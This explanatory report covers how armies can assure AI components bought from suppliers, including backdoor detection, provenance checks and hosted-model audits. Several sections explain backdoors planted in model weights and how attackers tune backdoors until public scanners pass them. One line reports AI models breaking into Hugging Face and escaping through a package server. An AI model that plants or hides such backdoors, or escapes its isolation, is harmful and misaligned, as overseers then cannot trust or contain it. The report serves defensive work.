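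For a buyer who has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly but starts it from numbers that only look random. To detect this, the buyer would have to solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. It doesn't cover the drone's vision model, which has many layers.

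*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to larger networks. It assumes that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can work out how it operates. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), such constructions are still far from practical.

This is consistent with TrojAI's high scores, because TrojAI's organisers made most of their backdoors by ordinary poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. The theorem matters most when the army distrusts the firm that trained the model. A clean scan can therefore be good evidence that nobody added poisoned pictures to the start-up's data, but it is much weaker evidence that the start-up itself is honest.

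### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a buyer can't be sure of finding a backdoor, it can try to disable any that might be there. Goldwasser and colleagues considered three ways:

- The trainer could prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers that it didn't choose alone. This costs much more computation than the training itself, and it doesn't suit a buyer who is paying for the firm's expertise in choosing the procedure.
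- The buyer could train the model a little further. But the authors showed that signature-based backdoors can be built to survive this.
- The buyer could add random noise to each input, to blur the trigger. This works if the buyer knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. For a large mark on a roof, enough noise to hide the mark might hide the vehicle too.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a buyer can sometimes remove even an undetectable backdoor. The method depends on the correct answers following a suitable pattern. As a simple example, suppose the correct answer f(x) is proportional to x. Instead of asking the model for f(x), the buyer picks a random number r, asks for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input is random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger, and repeating this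 with other values of r exposes occasional wrong answers. The buyer can do this without the model's weights. No one knows a similar rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a tank.

Practical removal methods have no such guarantee. One TrojAI team retrained a model on randomly labelled pictures until it lost both its accuracy and its backdoor, then restored the accuracy with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. TrojAI scored removal by multiplying the share of the trigger's success that a method eliminated by the share of normal performance that it kept, so a perfect score is 1. One method scored above 0.9 on street-sign classifiers, but its designers had other backdoored models of the same kind to learn from.

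The best entry for language models scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time after it was applied. Another entry cut that rate to about 41%, but the models then scored 25% on a four-choice knowledge test, the same as guessing. A newer method, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), requires the buyer to identify the trigger first. For most buyers, replacing a suspect model is safer than repairing it.

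### Why most flagged models are clean

Suppose a defence ministry scans 100,000 models, and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. The 1 in 1,000 rate is an assumption, since no reliable figure exists for models on sale.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
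| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Suppose a scanner correctly classifies 95% of backdoored models and 95% of clean ones, and 100 of the 100,000 models it checks have a backdoor. It would flag 5,090 models, but only 95 of them, or 1.9%, would have a backdoor, because there are so many more clean models that false alarms outnumber real finds. Published scanners can have the same problem. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks adapters for image-generating models, caught 96.55% of backdoored adapters with a false-alarm rate of 10.95%. If 1 in 1,000 adapters had a backdoor, fewer than 1% of those it flagged would have one.

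The ministry should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, not as sufficient grounds to reject the model or accuse its supplier. The most informative next step is to use a method that produces a candidate trigger, add that trigger to fresh inputs and see what the model does. If a painted patch makes tanks disappear from the drone's display, the army has demonstrated a problem, whether or not someone planted it.

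A second scanner also helps. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 27% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored, though counting only those models would miss about ten of the 100 backdoored ones instead of five. But their mistakes will overlap, because both can flag a clean model that has a natural weakness, so the ministry should choose scanners that work in different ways. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team.

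It also helps to scan the riskiest models first, because more of the flagged models will have backdoors. If 1 in 20 models from unknown publishers had a backdoor, half of those the same scanner flagged would have one. The ministry should measure the false-alarm rate itself, on models it trained from data it trusts. If it scans 299 of these models and gets no alarms, it can be 95% confident that the rate for similar models is below 1%.

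The estimate of only five backdoors among 94,910 cleared models, or about 1 in 19,000, assumes that the scanner catches 95% of the backdoors that real attackers use. An attacker can download a public scanner and adjust the backdoor until the model passes, as Khilar did. Against that attacker, the catch rate could be close to zero, and a cleared model would be no safer than an unscanned one. The ministry can make this harder by keeping some of its scanning methods secret, but it should still restrict what a cleared model can do on its own when a mistake could kill someone.

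## Checking that a supplied model is the one described and tested

An acceptance test or backdoor scan applies only to the model the tester had. The start-up may have built that model from something other than what it named in the contract. A hosting company may run a cheaper model than the one the army tested, or an update may replace the tested model months later. A valid digital signature does not rule out any of these problems.

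### Models sold under another name

The start-up might say it fine-tuned OWLv2 when it really started from an older, weaker model. The army can check by comparing the supplied model's weights with OWLv2's. Fine-tuning changes each weight only a little, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of the original model. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights don't match even if they share a design.

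A dishonest seller can disguise the match by reordering the units inside a layer, along with their connections. This doesn't change any of the model's answers, but a position-by-position comparison would then show no resemblance. A better test first pairs up the units that behave alike. Identifying a model by traits that survive such changes is called fingerprinting. A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training its model to give a peculiar answer to a secret question, which works like a harmless backdoor.

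A dispute in 2025 showed how hard such evidence can be to interpret. That July, an unidentified group calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis of Pangu Pro, a language model that Huawei had just released. The group measured how much certain weights varied within each layer, which gave a short profile of the whole model. The profiles of Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match, and the group concluded that Huawei had derived its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied having built Pangu Pro by further training another company's model.

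Even a correlation of 0.927 is not conclusive, because each profile contains only a few dozen numbers and unrelated models of similar design can have profiles of similar shape. The figure is informative only when compared with the correlations for many pairs of models known to be unrelated. Huawei's training records would have been better evidence than either the analysis or the denial.

If the seller won't release the weights, the army has to judge from the model's answers whether it descends from another model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, tested whether a suspected descendant agrees with its supposed parent more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 fairly small language models, the test found 80–90% of the real descendants, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were real descendants. As with backdoor scans, false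 alarms would make up a larger share of the flagged models if real descendants were rarer.

Two models can also give similar answers because one was distilled from the other, meaning that its developer trained it on the other model's answers. The new model picks up the other's habits without containing any of its weights. American security agencies said in September 2026 that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had collected billions of tokens from leading American models for distillation, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). A test that compares answers might therefore wrongly indicate that a Chinese model was built from an American model's weights.

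### Why descent is now a legal question

Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act makes a model's origin a legal concern for American defence buyers. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the removal of certain AI from its systems. The ban covers any AI, or "successor artificial intelligence", developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. It also covers AI from firms that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use such AI to perform Pentagon contracts. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, certain military operations and mission-critical functions.

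For other companies that are in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain US government lists, the statute only requires the secretary to consider issuing guidance against AI that poses a security risk. Contractors have to avoid that AI only if the secretary issues the guidance. The Congressional Research Service describes the section more broadly, as also prohibiting AI systems from those four countries in general.

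Qwen, developed by Alibaba, is an example. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to a list of Chinese military companies (CBS News, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, others to list of Chinese companies*), though Alibaba denied having military ties (Tech Times, *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30*, 2026). The listing stops the Pentagon from contracting directly with Alibaba. But a start-up can download Qwen's weights without a contract, and section 1532 bars it from using them on a Pentagon job only if the secretary has issued guidance that covers them.

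Knowing which model a product was built from doesn't always settle whether the ban applies. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained further on answers from its own model. Comparing weights would trace them to Meta, but DeepSeek developed them, so the ban appears to cover them. Conversely, an American start-up that fine-tunes a DeepSeek model could argue that it developed the new version itself, even though the weights are mostly DeepSeek's.

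In *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), the law firm Freshfields notes that the term "successor" could raise complex questions. The firm expects the government to demand certificates of compliance even from subcontractors. A subcontractor that signs a false certificate could be liable under the False Claims Act, the law behind the MORSECORP settlement. A start-up that doesn't know what its base model was built from would therefore take a risk by signing one.

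A broader Department of Homeland Security order, dated 24 July 2026 and published in October, tells civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. It also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). That wording seems to include the American start-up's fine-tuned version. Bot Mutiny notes that the order exempts national security systems and that agencies can request exceptions. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls third-party versions a major tracking challenge.

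### Hosted services that run a different model

The army's mission-planning assistant might run on a hosting company's computers. The company could save money by compressing the model or swapping in a smaller one, and the army would see only the answers. The army can't verify the model just by comparing its answers with those of a genuine copy, because a language model's wording is partly random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature.

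Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a statistical test for this problem. The army would use it as follows:

1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each from the hosted service.
2. Collect the same number from a copy of the official weights, using the same settings.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and count the positions at which both have the same token.
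4. Calculate the average match between two reference answers, plus the average match between two service answers, minus twice the average match between one of each.

The result is an estimate of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. If P is the reference, Q is the service and k(y, y′) counts the matching positions, then, apart from a scaling factor:

MMD = E[k(P, P)] + E[k(Q, Q)] − 2E[k(P, Q)]

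For example, suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two service answers, but a reference answer and a service answer match at only 15. The result is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10. If the service ran the reference model, the result would be close to zero. To check whether 10 could be due to chance, the army shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large, the army concludes that the service differs from the reference model.

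In simulations with compressed and watermarked models, the test's median detection rate was 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise text from its own service.) Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services, from nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did.

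The 11 services that failed were not necessarily cheating, because a watermark or a software mistake can also change the answers. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang co-founded one of the companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. But the paper discloses this, and the team published its code, so others can repeat the test.

A host that expects an audit can make detection much harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways a host could evade detection. For large Llama models, the equality test did no better than chance when the compressed version supplied only 20% of the answers. For smaller models, the test usually failed even when the compressed version supplied all the answers, which is a much weaker result than the median Gao and colleagues reported.

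Other methods that use only the answers did no better:

- Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style had earlier reached about 98% accuracy on different models and 80% on larger and smaller models from one family. They scored about 50%, the same as guessing, when one model was a compressed copy of the other.
- Asking the model its name fails if the host adds an instruction to give a false one.
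- Standard benchmarks barely register compression. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a knowledge test and its compressed version 77.8%.
- Turning off the randomness doesn't make exact comparison possible. Over 100 prompts, no service's answers exactly matched those from a local copy.

A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The army should therefore hide its test prompts among ordinary requests and not reuse them for long.

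The probabilities a model gives each token are better evidence of its identity than the text it produces, because even compressing the model changes them. But few services provide these probabilities in full, and they vary slightly with the hardware and software. The army also needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison, which it can't get if the developer keeps the weights secret.

Model developers can run comparisons themselves. In September 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, began publishing one called K2 Vendor Verifier. It sends the same requests to Moonshot's own service and to other firms that host Kimi, then checks how often each one calls a tool, such as a search engine, and whether the calls are in the right format. Some hosts called tools much less often than Moonshot's own service. These checks find faults that matter to users, whatever their cause.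 But Moonshot competes with these hosts, so a buyer should rerun the tests before relying on the published results.

Buyers of secret models can use the developer's official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models, using the equality test and a fingerprinting tool. At one reseller, the answers sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from OpenAI's on both a mathematics test and a science test. According to the paper, passing the equality test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts used.

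Newer audits try to separate dishonest substitution from an honest change of settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports how often its audit, called IRIS, flagged each kind of change:

| What the service changed | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Different base model | 78% |
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, much higher temperature | 30% |
| Same model, no randomness | 60% |
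| Same model, different reasoning effort | 61% |

The audit rarely flags a small temperature change, but it flags a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a real substitution. It also missed 22% of the cases in which another model gave every answer. A buyer who gets a flag should ask the host about its settings before alleging fraud.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses hosts that use a different model for only some of their answers. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how likely it would be to produce each answer the host returned. The host doesn't need to supply probabilities or disclose its temperature setting. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) examines the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show to users, so an auditor can check past sessions without sending new prompts.

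### Hardware attestation and mathematical proofs

A host can give stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. The chip holds a secret signing key from the factory. When the service starts, the system hashes the software and the weights, and the chip signs a statement, called a hardware attestation, containing the hashes and a random number from the buyer. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old attestation. The buyer checks the signature with the chip maker and compares the hashes with those of the version it tested. The buyer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected area, or the host could attest one model and send the requests to another.

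Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on one Nvidia H100 chip running a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With 64 requests at once, the service produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second, and the first token arrived 16% later. With a single request, output fell by 15%. A busy host would therefore lose little capacity, though the experiment didn't cover very large models that need many chips.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because the host has to agree to offer attestation. The buyer also needs to know what software the hashes stand for, which is easiest if the software is open source. The army has to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the host's building. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which lets someone with physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment extract signing keys from supposedly protected processors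 and forge attestations.

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the hardware. The host first publishes a commitment, a short string that ties the host to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, the host supplies a proof that those weights produced the answer. The buyer can check the proof quickly, but creating it takes far more computation than running the model.

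Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. zkLLM, published in 2024 by Sun, Li and Zhang, needed less than 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. That is still too slow for a planning assistant that soldiers expect to answer in seconds. The army could instead ask later for proofs of a few randomly chosen answers, which would deter a host from often substituting another model. The host would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the army will check.

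Attestations and proofs both show that the host ran a particular set of weights. They can't show what the weights were derived from or whether the model performs well, so the army still has to test the version that the hash identifies.

### Updates after acceptance

Pinning the accepted version by its hash keeps unexamined updates off the drones, including the kind that armed the Mir2k models. Pinning a hosted model usually means requesting a dated version by name, and the army depends on the host to supply that version.

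The army can use the equality test to check whether the model has changed since it accepted the service. It saves a set of answers on the day of acceptance and later compares new answers with them, so it doesn't need the weights. The test doesn't show whether a change is an improvement, and frequent testing causes false alarms. If the model stays the same all year, a weekly test with a 1% false-alarm rate still has a 41% chance of raising at least one false alarm. The army should repeat the test on fresh answers before acting on an alarm.

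The contract should require notice before any change that could affect the answers, including changes to the weights, the compression, the temperature, the standing instructions and the software that runs the model. Hosts also retire old versions, so the army should ask for a period in which it can test the new version while the old one is still available.

A regression test runs the same cases on both versions to find anything that has got worse. An average score can hide this. Suppose the start-up retrains the drone's model, and the army tests both versions on the same 10,000 vehicles:

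| | Vehicles | Old version misses | New version misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On grass | 9,000 | 450 (5%) | 250 (2.8%) |
| In snow | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 250 (25%) |
| All | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 500 (5%) |

Both versions find 95% of the vehicles, but the new one misses five times as many in snow, including at least 200 that the old version found. An army about to fight in winter should reject this update, though the change might not matter to one in the desert. An army should therefore set a separate limit on misses for each condition and list the cases that every new version has to get right, including those that earlier versions got wrong in the field. It should still test each version on fresh secret images.

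An update that passes can go first to a small part of the fleet. An army that owns 60,000 drones might update 600 first. If each of the 600 meets five vehicles, there will be 3,000 encounters. A new version that fails once in 1,000 encounters would then have a 95% chance of failing at least once. This helps only if someone notices and reports the failure, and if the first 600 drones fly in the same conditions as the others. The army should keep the old version ready so that it can switch back.

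Full testing of every update would be slow for a model that changes monthly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to speed up updates to medical devices. Normally, a manufacturer needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without applying again.

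The agency's final guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software contain three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a company whose software detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new make of scanner, on condition that the software performs no worse for any listed group of patients. If the retrained version doesn't meet that condition, the company can't release it under the plan.

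The army could write a similar plan into its contract. It might approve in advance any retraining on new photographs of vehicles the model already covers, provided the new version passes the regression test in every condition. A new base model or a new kind of target would need a full acceptance test. The FDA largely relies on manufacturers to run the agreed tests, but an army that knows little about a start-up would do better to run them itself and load only the version whose hash matches that of the version that passed.

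## Building a reliable system from parts by different suppliers

A drone may not be acceptable even if every part passes its own acceptance test. One reason is that small failure rates add up. Suppose a mission needs 40 parts to work, each part works on 99.5% of missions, and they fail independently. The chance that all 40 work is 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one mission in five fails.

For the whole drone to work on 99% of missions, each part would have to fail on only about one mission in 4,000. Showing that with 95% confidence would take around 12,000 failure-free trials of each part. Making the mission depend on fewer parts is usually cheaper. For example, a crash in the recognition software need not end the mission if the drone can still fly and send plain video.

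### When one component misreads another

A system can also fail even when every part meets its specification. The start-up's model gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Suppose the prime contractor bought the alert software from another firm, whose programmers assumed that 90% of boxes with a score of 0.9 contain an armoured vehicle. The start-up promised only that a higher score means a vehicle is more likely, and on the army's pictures just 60% of the boxes scored 0.9 contain one.

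The alert software compares two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart and treats them as independent checks. It assumes a 10% chance of error for each, multiplies the two to get 1%, and shows the operator a certainty of 99%. With the true error rate of 40%, the same multiplication would give 16%. Even 16% is too low, because the two pictures are almost identical and the model will probably make the same mistake in both. The certainty shown to the operator should be nearer 60%.

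The prime can correct this by calibrating the scores. It runs the model on labelled pictures from the army's conditions, groups the boxes by score, and counts how many in each group are right. The alert software then converts a score of 0.9 to 0.6, the share of boxes in that group that were right. But the conversion is reliable only for one version of the model, in conditions similar to those in the pictures. Snow, further compression or a retrained model can make it wrong without changing the interface, so the prime has to repeat the calibration and test the two components together after such changes.

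### Redundancy and common causes

Spare components can make a system more reliable. If two independent components each fail 1 time in 100, they fail together 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a fifth of each one's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as fog. The chance that both fail becomes:

0.2 × 0.01 + (0.8 × 0.01)² = 0.002064

The chance that both components fail is about 1 in 500, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Adding a third component with the same weakness would barely change this. Halving the share of failures with a common cause, from a fifth to a tenth, would reduce the chance to about 1 in 900.

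The army must also choose what happens when two recognition models disagree. If a detection by either model raises an alert, the drone misses a vehicle only when both models miss it, but the operator gets the false alarms of both. Requiring both models to agree reduces false alarms, but the drone then misses any vehicle that either model misses.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass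 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. Their individual failure rates imply only about 126 such tests if the programs failed independently. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

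Some of the students had made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot 180. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so using students from different universities didn't help. The programs were short and all solved one problem, so the tenfold excess may not apply elsewhere. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless.

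In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together 429 times in a million, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs calculated the wrong circle around three points, a mistake made by agents from different companies.

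Majority voting still reduced failures. Single programs failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. However, more than half of all the failures came from one bad program, which the other two programs in a group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because voting can't remove a mistake that most of the group's programs share.

### Products built on the same models

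Two companies can sell different products that share a foundation model, training data or both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effects of this sharing in three sets of answers from more than 350 language models in total. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 60% of the time on average. Wrong answers picked at random would match 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than that.

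Models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong answer. More accurate models were too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so buying the two best models may protect the buyer less than it expects. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models, but a buyer could use the tests of shared descent described earlier to look for one.

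Shared errors also make models poor at grading each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because it counted a wrong answer as correct when the grader had given the same one.

Newer experiments have had similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different small models' errors on estimation questions were correlated at r = 0.591. If n models are equally correlated, averaging their answers is about equivalent to averaging the answers of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent models. For 30 models that comes to 1.65, and adding more models would not raise it above 1.7.

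Voting can make a system less accurate than its best component. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but a buyer has no way of knowing which one to believe.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often every model is wrong at once, since no vote can then produce the right answer. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions, or 5.2%. An estimate based on correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like every model failing. Still, the result is a good reason to count joint failures directly instead of estimating them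 from pairs.

These experiments all used language models, so they give no figure for drones. But vision models that two start-ups had each fine-tuned from OWLv2 would be more obviously linked than many of the models tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and test against the same benchmarks.

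The army can measure for itself how often two models miss the same vehicles. Suppose it buys a second recognition model, in line with the Pentagon's two-source policy, and runs both models on the same 10,000 vehicles. Each misses 500. If the misses were independent, both models would miss about 25 of the same vehicles. If they both miss the same 200, the pair misses 2% of vehicles instead of 0.25%, and the photographs of those 200 may show why. A thermal camera might be a better second component than another vision model, since paint that disguises a vehicle from a colour camera doesn't hide a warm engine. But the thermal camera may depend on the same battery and computer as the first component.

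This kind of measurement can't establish extremely low rates of joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence at that level, for much the same reason that they can't show that a single program is extremely reliable.

### Limiting what a component can do

If the army can't rule out a bad component, it can design the drone so that a bad component does less damage.

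Fixed rules can limit what each component outputs. The recognition software only needs to send bounding boxes, labels and scores, so a short program can discard anything else. The flight controller can reject any command to leave a set area, whichever component sent it. Engineers can test these rules far more completely than they can test a vision model. However, the rules miss harmful outputs that look normal, such as a tank labelled as a lorry, because "lorry" is a valid label.

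A simple, verified fallback can take over from a complex component when a monitor detects that something looks wrong. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples that used pairs of separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, the programs controlling the wings' slats and flaps disconnected if their results differed too much, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Neither arrangement would catch an error common to both programs.

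The drone could fly home on a conventional autopilot, but not if an enemy has jammed the satellite navigation the autopilot depends on. No simple program can take over recognising tanks. If the model fails, a soldier has to recognise them on plain video, and needs to have kept in practice.

**Isolation.** The recognition software can run on its own processor or in a restricted part of a shared one, without passwords, radio access or permission to change other programs. Malicious code hidden in a model file would then have little to steal or damage. Software can still escape through the remaining connections. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, got out through their package server. Isolation also doesn't prevent the recognition software from sending incorrect bounding boxes through its permitted connection.

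A log of the drone's camera images, the boxes drawn around detected objects, the software versions and the operator's decisions lets investigators find out which component failed, which matters when suppliers blame each other. It doesn't prevent the first accident. The component must not be able to edit its own log. A log stored on board is lost if the drone crashes behind enemy lines, but sending it by radio uses scarce bandwidth and can reveal the drone's position.

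Requiring an operator to approve each target catches false alarms better than misses, because the operator can reject a barn that the model has marked as a tank but is never asked about a tank that the model missed. Approval also becomes a formality if alerts arrive too quickly, if most are false, or if the picture is too blurred to judge. The misleading "99%" in the earlier example would also encourage the operator to agree with the model. The army should therefore include wrongly marked targets in its trials and measure how often soldiers approve them.

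### Combining the suppliers' evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. For the drone, the main claim might be: "This drone can point out armoured vehicles to a trained operator, by day and without snow." The authors break that into smaller claims until they reach ones that evidence can support. Part of an illustrative case might look like this:

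| Claim | Evidence | Who provides it | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model finds 95% of vehicles in the stated conditions | Secret test and field trial | Army | The enemy uses unfamiliar vehicles |
| The drone runs the tested model | Hash check at start-up | Prime | An update bypasses the check |
| The alert software interprets scores correctly | Calibration results and a joint test | Start-up and prime | Either supplier changes its software |
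| A wrong box can't fire a weapon | Inspection of the design | Prime | Someone later connects the two |
| Operators reject most wrong boxes | Trial with soldiers | Army | Operators have more drones to watch |

The start-up and the alert-software firm could each deliver excellent test reports without showing that the scores mean the same thing to both, so someone has to be responsible for checking this. Bright and colleagues recommend assigning integration risk to whoever can best manage it, typically the prime contractor, while each supplier remains responsible for its own module's performance.

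Uncertainty accumulates in an argument much as the risk of failure does in a machine with many parts. If the main claim depends on ten independent supporting claims, and the army is 99% sure of each, it should be only about 90% sure that all ten are true.

A long document can also hide a weak argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. The army could reduce this risk by paying someone outside the project to look for flaws in the safety case, and by recording the doubts that remain.

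### What a supplier has to state

A test result can be reused in another system only if the new buyer knows what the test assumed. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996 because its guidance unit reused software from Ariane 4. The engineers had left one calculation unprotected because its value could never grow too large on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, the value overflowed, and the unit shut down. The backup unit had just failed in the same way because it ran the same software.

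For the start-up's evidence to be reusable, it should state at least:

- the job the model is for, the objects it covers, and any uses that the start-up forbids or advises against
- the camera, height, angle, light and weather in which it tested the model
- the exact version, including its compression, and the hardware it ran on
- what counted as a failure, how many trials there were and how the start-up chose them
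- what the confidence scores mean, and on which pictures it checked them
- known weaknesses, and what other components must do to compensate
- the base model and main datasets
- which changes would make the results out of date.

A second army buying the same model could then reuse the results for daylight and pay only for new tests in snow. If the start-up says only that its model is "95% accurate", the second army has to repeat the daylight tests too. Some suppliers will hesitate to list weaknesses that a competitor or an enemy could exploit, so the buyer may have to keep the list confidential.

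### Replacing a supplier

The army should know how it would replace the start-up before coming to depend on it. Bright and colleagues describe several kinds of lock-in, including software that works on only one company's platform, data in a format that is hard to move, and staff who know only one product. Users also get used to a model's quirks, and their trust in it doesn't transfer to the next one. Switching can be expensive even for ordinary office software. Bright and colleagues cite the US Department of Agriculture, which chose Microsoft's product over Google's at an extra cost of $112 million to avoid even higher switching costs.

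They recommend that contracts specify how the buyer can export its data and what help the supplier must give during a move. The supplier should also hand over descriptions of the design, interfaces and test procedures. They recommend ONNX, an open format for models, and expect it to let models move between vendors' software without losing performance. This may not always hold, because conversion can change a model's numerical results, so the converted version needs testing. Another company's model needs a full acceptance test, fresh calibration and new trials with soldiers, whatever its format. The army can reuse its secret test set and much of the assurance case's structure.

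The Pentagon had to replace a supplier in 2026 after a dispute over terms of use. It had used Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February, Defense Secretary Hegseth formally determined on 3 March that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

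That period ended on 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not explain what the 90% measured, and he had an interest in reporting success. He also said that Maven, the military's main targeting and intelligence platform, had switched months earlier, and that its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude.

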